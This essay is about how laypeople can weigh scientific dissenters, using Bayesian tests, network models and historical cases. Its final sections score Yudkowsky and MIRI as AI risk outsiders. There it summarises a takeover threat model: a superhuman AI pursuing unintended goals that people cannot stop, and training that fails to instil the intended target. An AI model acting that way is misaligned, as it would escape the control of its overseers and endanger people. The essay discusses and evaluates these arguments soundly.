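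The number of disputes would matter more than the number of readers. Suppose that 80% of dissenters who were wrong fail the test of standing, compared with 60% of those who were right. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 80 disputes of each kind, and it might be hard to find 80 in which the dissenter was right.

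## How much a failed test should lower belief

Such an experiment would show how often dissenters fail a test when they are right and how often they fail it when they are wrong. A layperson who has just seen a dissenter fail wants to know how likely that person is to be right anyway. People often confuse these questions. How much a failure should lower belief depends on how many dissenters who were wrong also failed, and on how rarely dissenters are right in the first place. Famous cases such as Semmelweis, Wegener and Lykoudis, who each failed at least one test, add to the confusion because they can make failing seem to mean little without providing either figure.

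### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 dissenters are arguing against their fields and that 10 of them are right, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that 60% of those who are right fail a lay test, as do 90% of those who are wrong. These figures are made up.

| | Fail the test | Pass the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Total | 897 | 103 | 1,000 |

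The false-negative rate comes from the top row, where 6 of the 10 dissenters who are right fail the test. The chance that a dissenter who fails is right comes from the first column, and is 6 in 897, or 0.67%. The test does fail most dissenters who are right, but that doesn't make a particular dissenter who failed likely to be right. The 0.67% doesn't show that the test works well either, since a dissenter picked at random had only a 1% chance of being right before the test.

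Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a result occurs among dissenters who are right than among those who are wrong. For failing, it is 0.60 / 0.90, or two thirds. This lowers the odds that a dissenter is right from 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, to 1 to 148.5, which is the same 0.67% probability as before. For passing, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.10, or 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%.

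So failing this test cuts the odds that a dissenter is right by only a third. A layperson is justified in thinking that a dissenter who fails is almost certainly wrong, but mainly because almost all the dissenters were wrong to begin with. With other base rates, the probability that a dissenter who fails the same test is right can be very different.

| Base rate | Chance of being right after failing | Chance of being right after passing |
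|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |

If 10% of dissenters are right in one kind of dispute and 1% in another, a dissenter who fails the test in the first is more likely to be right than one who passes in the second. So knowing the kind of dispute can matter more than knowing the test result. If the Fermat prize entries are typical of one kind of dispute and medical hypotheses of another, the same failed test should leave a layperson with very different beliefs in the two cases.

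Evidence about the science itself can easily outweigh a failed test. Suppose a dissenter who failed then makes a surprising prediction, and such predictions come true for 80% of dissenters who are right and 2% of those who are wrong. If this one comes true, the likelihood ratio is 40, and the chance that the dissenter is right rises from 0.67% to about 21%. Goldman's preference for track records makes sense for this reason.

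### Markers that carry no information

A marker is useless if it is equally common among dissenters who are right and those who are wrong. If 90% of both groups complain that journals rejected their work, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the complaint should neither raise nor lower belief. Ridicule is probably almost as uninformative, since experts laugh at most ideas they consider absurd. A sympathetic biography may show that its hero had some marker, and even that most vindicated dissenters had it, without showing that the marker is useful.

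Nearly all dissenters, right or wrong, fail the test of agreeing with expert consensus, so failing it gives a layperson almost no information about which dissenters are right. Consensus matters a great deal, but the low base rate for dissenters already accounts for it, because that rate is low only if majorities are usually right. A layperson who starts at 1% because the experts disagree with a dissenter, and then goes lower for the same reason, has counted that disagreement twice. The size of the minority is separate evidence, and could reasonably have led a layperson to rate Morawska's chances above Duesberg's.

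Professional standing can be double-counted in the same way. Scientists who published dissenting papers in professional journals had already passed some test of standing, so a base rate drawn from them would be too high for a retired engineer with a theory of gravity.

### Several failures are not always several reasons

A dissenter often fails more than one test, and it is natural to treat each failure as a fresh reason for doubt. Suppose that failing on standing and failing on responsibility each multiply the odds by two thirds. If the two were independent, together they would multiply the odds by four ninths, and a 1% chance would fall to 0.45%. But the correct rule for two markers, A and B, is

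likelihood ratio for both = [P(A | right) / P(A | wrong)] × [P(B | A, right) / P(B | A, wrong)]

The second bracket measures how much B adds once A is known. If referees reject nearly everyone without a university post, nearly all dissenters without one will have no papers, whether they are right or wrong. The second bracket is then close to 1, and the chance stays near 0.67%.

Multiplying test results as if they were independent distorts the estimate more for dissenters who pass the tests than for those who fail. If passing one test multiplies the odds that a dissenter is right by 4, passing two independent tests multiplies them by 16, which raises a 1% chance to 14%. But Duesberg's post, honours and publications came largely from one successful career, so anyone who counted them as separate evidence would have greatly overestimated the chance that he was right.

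Experts' opinions can depend on one another too, even when nobody is biased or lazy. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes a game in which players take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The fourth player draws two blue and one red, but has heard the first three say "red".

The first player must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with the fourth player's own draw, two reds would give three marbles of each colour and three reds would give a red majority, so the first announcement alone is enough to tip the fourth player towards red. The second player may have reasoned the same way, so the second announcement adds only a little. The third player would have said "red" almost regardless of their own draw, so the third announcement adds almost nothing. The fourth player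 says "red", and so does everyone afterwards. A hundred people may end up agreeing because of a couple of draws. In laboratory versions of the game, groups largely failed to use all the information their members held, as the theory predicts. Some players ignored the crowd and announced what their own marbles suggested, which gave better information to the people behind them.

### What a stricter test costs

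A layperson can set the test's threshold at any of Anderson's eight steps of expertise. A higher threshold excludes more dissenters who are wrong and also more who are right. The table shows the results of applying three invented versions of the test to the same 1,000 dissenters.

| Version | Right dissenters who fail | Wrong dissenters who fail | Chance of being right after passing | Chance of being right after failing |
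|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 of 10 | 594 of 990 | 1.7% | 0.50% |
| Middle | 6 of 10 | 891 of 990 | 3.9% | 0.67% |
| Strict | 9 of 10 | 980 of 990 | 9.1% | 0.91% |

As a test gets stricter, failing it becomes weaker evidence against a scientist, and passing it becomes stronger evidence in their favor. Almost everyone fails a very strict test, so failing it hardly changes the starting figure of 1%. People who won't listen to a dissenter without a Nobel Prize may be right not to listen, but the missing prize is a very weak reason.

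Making a test stricter means trusting fewer scientists who are wrong but rejecting more who are right, so how strict it should be depends on what the layperson wants to do. A journalist who needs one reliable expert to quote loses little by using a strict test, because there are plenty of experts. A health official looking for neglected treatments would do better with a lenient test, because a second check can remove the treatments that don't work. Only new information, such as the result of a trial, can reduce both errors at once.

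### When a doubtful claim is worth checking

The health official doesn't have to believe a dissenter in order to test the claim. If p is the probability that the claim is right, B the benefit of finding that out and C the cost of the test, then the test is worth running when

p × B > C

For a dissenter who fails in the example with a 1% base rate, p is 6 in 897, so the benefit has to be about 150 times the cost. For one who passes, it has to be only 26 times the cost. If the base rate is 10%, the benefit for a dissenter who fails has to be only about 15 times the cost. At the 150-to-1 ratio, a $100,000 trial would need a potential benefit of $15 million, and a cure for a disease as common as ulcers could plausibly be worth that much. The case for a trial of Lykoudis's pill rests on this kind of calculation.

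B should include only the benefit the test adds. If someone else would have made the same discovery five years later, B covers only those five years. A test can also miss a true effect, which lowers p. The dissenter usually supplies the estimate of B and has an incentive to inflate it, and a big enough B would justify testing almost anything. Someone deciding whether to pay for a test should estimate B independently, and should also consider that claims of enormous benefits are probably less likely to be true than claims of modest ones.

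Officials may also have 897 such claims and only enough money to test five. A quick first check helps a lot. Suppose that a specialist's afternoon of reading would let through 90% of the failing dissenters who are right and 10% of those who are wrong. That leaves about 5 right and 89 wrong, and raises the chance of being right from 0.67% to 5.7%. The expensive trial is then worth running if the benefit of a correct claim is only about 18 times the trial's cost.

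Sometimes it makes sense to act on a claim as well as test it. In 1846 the first maternity clinic in Vienna lost about 350 more mothers than it would have at the second clinic's death rate. An obstetrician who gave Semmelweis's explanation only a 1% chance of being right could still have expected handwashing to save three or four lives a year. Washing required only some chlorine solution and a few minutes at a basin, so it was worth doing. The argument would not apply to a treatment with serious risks of its own, such as removing patients' teeth to cure insanity.

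### Pursuit without belief

Philosophers call it pursuit when scientists work on a hypothesis they do not yet believe. The American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuit from belief in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), and gave a rule for when pursuit is rational. In von Eckardt's summary (*Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, 1990), it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its theories are improving at solving problems faster than those of any rival. A scientist could then accept the established theory, because it solves more problems today, while working on a newer one that is catching up. Von Eckardt criticised the rule, looking especially at whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

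Laudan's rule is least helpful for a lone dissenter. A theory that nobody works on makes no progress, so the rule never gives anyone a reason to start working on it. Lykoudis's idea had no rate of progress in 1967, because nobody else was working on it.

More recent philosophers have tried other criteria. *Rationally warranted promise* begins from physics, where researchers have worked for years on theories meant to go beyond the Standard Model, the best current theory of matter. None of these theories has strong evidence, yet many physicists are convinced that the work is worthwhile. In his doctoral thesis, the philosopher Rune Nyrup treats pursuing a theory as a decision. He asks whether scientists should always pursue the best-supported theory, and whether reasons for pursuing a theory are just weak reasons for accepting it. The cost rule suggests that both answers are no. A cheap test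 of an unlikely idea can be more worthwhile than an expensive refinement of a likely one, and the cost of testing an idea has nothing to do with whether it is true.

Continental drift is probably the clearest case. In 2012, Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued that the theory was worth pursuing in its early decades and that geologists who dismissed it as unworthy of pursuit were irrational. In 2020, they defended geologists' reasons for not accepting Wegener's theory. These positions are compatible. Fano and Macchia estimated the probability of drift for a geologist of the 1930s at about 42%, or about 7% on less favourable assumptions. A geologist could remain unconvinced at either figure, but even 7% is high for an idea that would overturn the subject, and matching rocks on either side of an ocean was inexpensive compared with what it could settle. The Carnegie Institution evidently agreed,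 since it paid for du Toit's journey.

According to *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift*, Wegener's hypotheses fitted together very well from his own point of view, while to his opponents the theory clashed with much of what everyone knew. That clash gave his opponents a reason not to believe in drift, but the many kinds of evidence the theory tied together were a reason to look further. Geologists may have found this hard to see because the theory looked so different to the two sides.

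Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, likewise argue that in the 1950s supporters of the bacterial hypothesis could reasonably have held on to it after Palmer's negative result, and that they still had promising experiments to do. Pathologists already used silver stains routinely to find the spiral bacteria of syphilis, so anyone who doubted Palmer's result could have asked him to repeat his work with one. Other researchers had reported as early as 1925 that some bacteria resist acid better than others, which weakened the claim that no bacteria could live in the stomach. In 1957 Charles Lieber and André Lefèvre reported how an antibiotic affected the stomach's acid and ammonia, which could have led doctors to try antibiotics on ulcers.

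Research worth pursuing can still fail. The bacterium was very hard to grow, and a research group that started in 1955 might well have given up. The argument also doesn't imply that specialists were unreasonable to blame acid, since they could have kept treating acid while a few colleagues looked for bacteria. Radomski and colleagues point out that if the idea was worth pursuing and almost nobody pursued it, it is a further question whether anyone was to blame. Each specialist may have made a sensible choice, and looking for bacteria may have been no particular person's job.

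### How sharing results can sink a true idea

Zollman has used computer simulations to study how a community of sensible researchers could leave such a gap. In Zollman (2007), *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, he took a model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one. The old drug works for 50% of patients, and everyone knows it. The new drug works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation then runs as follows:

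1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is the better one.
2. Every doctor whose belief is above 0.5 gives the new drug to 1,000 patients. The others give the old drug.
3. Doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have all gone back to the old drug or are all nearly certain that the new one is better.

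Results from the old drug provide no evidence about the new one, so if every doctor returns to the old drug, the community never discovers its mistake.

Bad luck early on can lead a doctor to abandon the better drug. If a doctor gives the new drug to 1,000 patients and s of them recover, the likelihood ratio in favour of the new drug is (0.501 / 0.499) raised to the power 2s − 1,000. The expected number of recoveries is 501, but about one batch in ten has 480 or fewer. With exactly 480, the ratio is 0.85, which lowers a doctor's confidence in the new drug from 53% to 49%, and the doctor abandons it. Nearly half of all batches (46%) give at least slight evidence against the new drug.

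When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch lowers everyone's confidence at once, and several in a row can drive them all back to the old drug. Zollman compared this with a ring, in which each doctor hears from only two neighbours. If doctors in one part of the ring have bad luck, those elsewhere keep using the new drug, and their results can later win the others back. Doctors in the ring took longer to agree but were more often right. Zollman used the term "transient diversity" for disagreement that lasts long enough to protect a good idea and then ends.

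Stubbornness can have the same effect. In a later version of the model, Zollman gave some communities much stronger starting opinions, so that a few bad batches could not change them. Among these, the well-connected communities did best, because they eventually had enough evidence to overcome their starting opinions. The poorly connected ones did badly, and many had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

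A dissenter who is probably wrong can therefore still be useful to a field. The last doctor using the new drug may have weaker evidence than all the colleagues who gave it up, yet be the only one whose results could correct them. *The mix matters* uses the same kind of model to study disagreement. It traces the conflict between compromising with opponents and inquiring successfully to how rules about what to believe combine with rules about what to investigate. A scientist could defer to the majority about what to believe and still keep running the unpopular experiment.

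### How far the simulations reach

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with a wider range of settings and found that the ring has an advantage in only a small part of that range. With six doctors, when the new drug worked 51% of the time instead of 50.1%, the ring was right only about 2 percentage points more often. At 53% and above there was no difference. The advantage shrinks because a better drug produces fewer misleading batches. At 51%, about a quarter of batches of 1,000 patients make the new drug look worse than the old one, and at 53% fewer than 3% do.

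Larger communities also gained little from limited communication. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the ring was right in every run and the fully connected community in 99.12% of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected community. The ring's advantage in accuracy grew when each doctor treated fewer patients per round. So limiting communication helps most when a few researchers with little data are comparing nearly equal options.

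Changing the assumptions can reverse the result. If researchers occasionally try the option they think is worse, full communication can be better than the ring. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that nobody should advise real scientists to share less, because no field knows in advance how hard its problem is or how its members will behave. Treating more patients or recruiting more doctors improves accuracy with much smaller drawbacks. Where data are scarce, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that doctors test which drug is better, even if this gives worse results in the short term, instead of always using the one they currently prefer. This amounts to telling scientists to pursue some ideas they do not believe.

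The finding that has held up best is that some temporary disagreement helps with difficult problems. Zollman himself agrees in a 2025 survey of the field, citing experiments in which groups of volunteers searching for good solutions sometimes did better when they saw less of one another's work. He adds that people left to themselves may explore too little, because each person who explores bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

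The historical evidence for Zollman's model is weaker. He illustrated the model with the ulcer story, treating Palmer's result as the misleading batch that everyone saw. But Radomski and colleagues found that few researchers were working on bacteria before Palmer published, so the story doesn't fit the model, and they doubt that another example will be easy to find. In a suitable case, a field would have pursued the better theory and then dropped it mainly because misleading results had spread, not because of dogmatism or bias. They also argue that when a mistaken study circulates widely, more people have the chance to notice the mistake. Šešelja and Straßer think too little information passed between researchers in the ulcer case, because the warning about Palmer's type of stain had been in print since 1940.

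Continental drift fits the idea of transient diversity better, although Americans did not reject it because of misleading results. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* describes how some European scientists kept investigating drift after others had lost interest, as did a larger share of the few earth scientists in Europe's colonies and former colonies. Geologists had no standard way of taking notes, and most of them trusted only work by people they knew or about areas they knew. This slowed the spread of good evidence, but it also kept the American rejection of drift from ending research on it elsewhere. When geophysicists began measuring ancient magnetism in rocks in the 1950s, the hypothesis was still available to test.

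### When dissent does harm

So far, the only harm considered from pursuing a wrong idea has been the expense of testing it, and many people think this leaves out most of the damage. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticises the philosopher Miriam Solomon for praising dissent without considering how people have used it in recent decades as a political tool against scientific evidence, such as the evidence linking tobacco to cancer. A cigarette company did not need to prove smoking safe, because it gained from every year in which the public thought the question was open.

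Harm inside science comes mainly from delay. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, by Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor, addresses the problem that whatever keeps scientists exploring different options can also stop them settling quickly on the right one. If a new drug is much better, patients suffer for every month that a stubborn minority keeps prescribing the old one. Wu and O'Connor think some ways of producing diversity are impractical or unethical, and they prefer measures such as having funding bodies coordinate what different groups work on, which does not require anyone to be ignorant or stubborn.

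The models give less support to dissent when some participants are insincere. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a simulation by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some agents try only to persuade the others, regardless of the truth. Communities with more connections did better in that simulation. False claims are also hard to take back. Zollman's survey describes a model in which people pass on a correction only if they had already picked up the mistake, so the correction never spreads as far as the mistake did.

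Separating pursuit from belief answers part of this objection. Duesberg's theory did its worst damage when it reached a government. A laboratory that quietly tested the theory would have harmed nobody except perhaps its own budget. But the separation is hard to maintain in public. An official trial tells newspapers that the experts take an idea seriously, and patients may not wait for the result. If H is the harm that a test does by lending credit to a claim that is wrong, the rule becomes

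p × B > C + (1 − p) × H

With p at 0.67%, a harm H as large as the cost of the test doubles the benefit required, from about 150 times the cost to about 300 times. For many claims H is close to zero, because the public has never heard of them and would not act on them. H can be very large for a claim that vaccines are dangerous, and larger still if an industry or a campaign is ready to advertise the investigation.

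Suppressing harmful dissent is difficult because the people best placed to call it harmful are usually the ones it contradicts. When Klein protested against an inquiry into Semmelweis's figures, he may have sincerely believed that it would damage a great teaching hospital over a coincidence. Putting conditions on a test of the dissenter's claim seems safer than forbidding the test. Before it begins, the dissenter can publicly agree on the method and on what result would count as a failure, as Lykoudis came close to doing in his letter to the minister. Agreeing on these conditions beforehand would also make it harder to explain away a negative trial, as Pauling did twice.

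## How AI risk outsiders score on the same tests

The disputes over childbed fever, continental drift and ulcers are settled, but nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster. A layperson can score the people who warn of one, but cannot check the scores against the outcome. Some of these people helped to build machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, while others, the AI risk outsiders, have had no research career in it.

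The clearest case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The charity became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky argues that an AI much more capable than people will by default pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that people will be unable to stop it. By 2022 he thought it almost certain that such an AI would kill everyone. His institute's conduct and reputation have changed a good deal, so this case needs separate scores for 2012, 2018 and the end of 2026.

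### Holden Karnofsky's evaluation in 2012

Yudkowsky never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, whose interviewer found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his essays. In 2012 he published mainly on Less Wrong, a forum he had started. Anderson's ranking has no step for the self-taught, so a strict reader would put him on the lowest one, with laypeople. But in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), the investor Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general-purpose AI at Google, as saying that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says".

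Tallinn was talking to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Karnofsky had already written on the blog of GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. He did not think the institute was a strong choice for a donor, however. In May 2012 he explained why. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used only public information, as a layperson would have to, and several of his reasons amount to lay tests:

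- Endorsements. Claims with such enormous implications ought to have won more impressive supporters if the institute had argued them well. Its two famous backers, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific views and seemed to disagree with them.
- Feedback. The institute had passed up chances to test its abilities, for example by producing an invention that outsiders would recognise as useful.
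- Claims to superior reasoning. Its supporters implied that they reasoned better than other people, but had no prizes, successful companies or similar achievements to show for it. Karnofsky thought this let them blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning instead of re-examining their arguments.
- Management. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget.

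Karnofsky also argued about the science, which he had avoided for years because he thought others were better qualified. His best-known objection was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, a system that acts to achieve a goal. He expected it to be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He was more than 90% confident that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

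The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique and replied that he generally agreed, saying its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most-upvoted article ever on Less Wrong, and the institute's staff posted two replies. The institute's response counts for a lot on Anderson's test of responsibility. But Less Wrong's readers were mostly sympathetic and few were specialists, so debating there is a weaker form of exposure to criticism than submitting papers to a journal.

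### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had grown out of GiveWell, and had made AI risk one of its focus areas. That year, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described how he had reasoned in 2012. He had assumed that such an important question must have experts somewhere. Since they did not endorse the institute, he inferred that they knew of strong objections and had not bothered to publish them. His best guess at the objection was his own point about tools.

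Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no interest in AI risk or were afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a case very similar to the institute's, and Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match human values. None of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky saw used his argument about tools. A conference early in 2015 convinced him that researchers had no hidden objections. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful actions, also persuaded him that agents might be easier to build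 than tools.

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the question. Tests based on endorsements work poorly in such cases, because specialists who have never examined a claim will be silent about it whether it is true or false. Their silence therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Karnofsky decided to treat missing endorsements as weaker evidence in future.

Karnofsky's reversal is not fully independent evidence that Yudkowsky was right. He changed his mind partly because he had come to think more highly of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members already worried about AI. He was unsure that he had been right to change, and said he would not necessarily call people who kept his old view unreasonable. He now also has a conflict of interest, because his wife is president of the AI company Anthropic,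 according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Anthropic did not exist in 2016, so this cannot explain his change of mind, but it matters to anyone who cites him today.

### Nick Bostrom's better reception

Bostrom is an outsider to machine learning too. His doctorate is in philosophy, which puts him on about the fourth of Anderson's eight steps if his skills count as relevant. But in 2014 he was a professor at Oxford, where he directed a research institute on threats to humanity's future, and a university press published his book. A layperson would have had much less reason to dismiss him than to dismiss Yudkowsky.

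The two men made similar arguments, and Bostrom, who had a post at Oxford, got a hearing. Good standing had not spared Oliver Wendell Holmes from attack over childbed fever or persuaded American geologists to listen to du Toit on continental drift, but it may have made the difference for Bostrom. His book also differed in other ways. Karnofsky thought it stated the argument more clearly and carefully than the institute had, and it appeared when rapid progress in AI was making the subject seem less remote.

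Bostrom's book was better received than Yudkowsky's writing, but in 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote that its arguments were somewhat developed versions of Yudkowsky's and had several of the same gaps. In particular, both relied on AI making a very sudden leap in ability, which many researchers in the field have since come to doubt. A layperson who trusted Bostrom but not Yudkowsky would have judged largely the same theory differently depending on who presented it.

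### What reviewers thought of MIRI's papers

MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013, which gave outsiders something new to check. In 2016 Open Philanthropy arranged a review that a layperson couldn't do. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, and four technical advisers reviewed most of them. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research could make AI safer. Most of the research concerned how a machine could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it had no time to prove.

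Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers thought an intelligent graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years without a supervisor. They also thought the research especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training large neural networks) led to powerful AI within 20 years.

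MIRI had predicted in writing that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its authors. Recording this beforehand was honest, and the prediction came true. But if MIRI was right, the review was not evidence of whether it had made progress, which leaves a layperson with very little to go on.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It was unsure of its own assessment because few people were qualified to make one, and it thought the research would be very valuable if the reviewers had underrated it. This is a good example of pursuit without belief. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. One of its reservations was that MIRI's undiplomatic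 manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended another $3.75 million over three years.

### Private research

In November 2018 MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which it would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them (*2018 Update*). Anderson counts refusing to share data as a bad sign only when there is no good reason for it, so MIRI's score depends on whether its reasons were good.

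One reason was safety. MIRI was looking for new foundations that would make AI easier to understand and its goals easier to control, and it feared that a deep insight might also help others build more powerful AI. Its researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings because they did not have to worry about where each idea might lead. Biologists who work on dangerous viruses face a similar problem, and a layperson could accept this as a good reason.

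Another reason for MIRI's policy was that the staff expected to work faster without pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Anderson's test is meant to reward people who accept that pressure. MIRI admitted that the policy would bring it less scientific feedback from outsiders and make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support. The director, Nate Soares, also wrote that he was explaining his own thinking and not trying to persuade every rational reader to share it.

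In 2018 MIRI wrote that none of the staff involved in the new research expected it to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares reported that it had "largely failed". He did not know whether the fault lay in the theory, MIRI's execution or the difficulty of the subject, and outsiders couldn't help him find out because they had not seen the work. He deserves credit for announcing the failure. Open Philanthropy had by then supplied $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI listed as that year's support, so MIRI's main funder had been backing work that it could not openly ask outside experts to review.

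MIRI's secrecy policy covered its search for a solution, but its reasons for expecting a catastrophe had been in print for years, and anyone could criticize them. So the policy is a good reason to distrust MIRI's claims about its own progress, but a much weaker reason to distrust its warnings.

### Whether the 2012 verdict was a false negative

Rejecting a dissenter is a false negative only if the dissenter is right, and whether that is so varies among the claims Karnofsky was judging. His verdict on MIRI has mostly held up. He doubted that it could solve the problem it had set itself, outside reviewers were unimpressed four years later, and in 2020 it gave up its most ambitious attempt.

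Karnofsky also inferred from the lack of endorsements that experts had strong objections to worrying about alignment, which by his own account was a mistake. Many leading AI researchers now treat alignment as a serious problem, so the endorsement test did produce a false negative on this narrower claim. He limited the effect of this error by continuing to investigate. He had never dismissed the risk itself, and he wrote in a 2016 blog post for Open Philanthropy that effective altruists had been early to notice an important issue he had once seen as their "strange preoccupation".

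Yudkowsky's strongest claim, that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, remains unsettled. If it is true, Karnofsky's verdict on it will also have been a false negative. Karnofsky's change of mind does not show that it is true, since a problem can be serious without being almost certainly fatal.

### The book and the current score

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. Kraus (2025) recalls the post in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. By then MIRI had shifted its main effort from research to policy and public outreach (MIRI 2024).

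The book reached second place in Apple's British nonfiction chart, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An earlier collection of responses by Mowshowitz quotes Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calling it "essential reading". That praise comes from the book's own website, where there was no reason to quote researchers who disliked it. Reviewers who took the danger seriously still had complaints. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a wake-up call that was a chore to read. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and thought they had not fully explained its premises.

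Anderson counts it against scientists if they go to the press or politicians before making their case to experts. MIRI had been making its case for more than twenty years, although seldom in journals. A few of its papers passed ordinary peer review. The one that impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewer appeared in the proceedings of a computer science conference in 2015. MIRI says *The Journal of Philosophy* later accepted a paper on decision theory that Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein.

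Yudkowsky's position on Anderson's ranking has hardly changed, but prominent AI scientists now publicly share some of his concern. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's own introduction to the subject, notes that the three most-cited living AI scientists have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

| Check | Yudkowsky and MIRI, 2012 | End of 2018 | End of 2026 |
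|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Fail: no degree, and little in print outside his own forum | Unclear: MIRI had some reviewed papers and a major funder, but its research had not impressed most reviewers | Unclear: still no degree, but eminent scientists share the basic worry |
| Honesty | Pass: accepted public criticism of its failings | Pass: open about the costs of secrecy | Pass: announced its own failure, though Yudkowsky says little about his early forecasts |
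| Responsibility | Unclear: long replies to critics, mostly on its own forum | Fail: most new research private | Unclear: a public argument that anyone can attack, but in a popular book |
| Consensus | Unclear: few specialists had considered the question | Unclear: growing interest in the problem, little in MIRI's approach | Unclear on whether the danger is serious; fail on near-certain extinction |

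### The forecasting record

Yudkowsky has been making predictions in public for over twenty-five years, so he has a track record, which is the evidence Goldman prefers. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) listed several predictions that he considered wrong or overconfident, including the first three in the table.

| Date | What Yudkowsky or MIRI expected | What has happened |
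|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010 and by default lead to human extinction | It has not arrived |
| 2001 | His institute would build an AI beyond human ability between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would have a few deep insights, and its AI would then rapidly improve itself | Large companies have made rapid progress using enormous amounts of computing power and data |
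| 2008 | Even an AI that only answered questions would need goals of its own | Companies sold question-answering systems first, then turned them into agents |
| 2018 | Training an AI towards a target would not ensure that it adopted that target | Some experiments support this |

Garfinkel said he had cherry-picked his examples and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replied that the early forecast resembled the current one, since both predicted extinction from a new technology with far more confidence than other people had. He also objected that Yudkowsky had explained how he came to worry about AI but had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken his failed forecasts into account.

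In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky relied on a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising a single quantity, called utility. Critics answered that this implies little about how a real AI would behave. Karnofsky had made a related point about Google Maps in 2012, noting that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of a program that has no desires.

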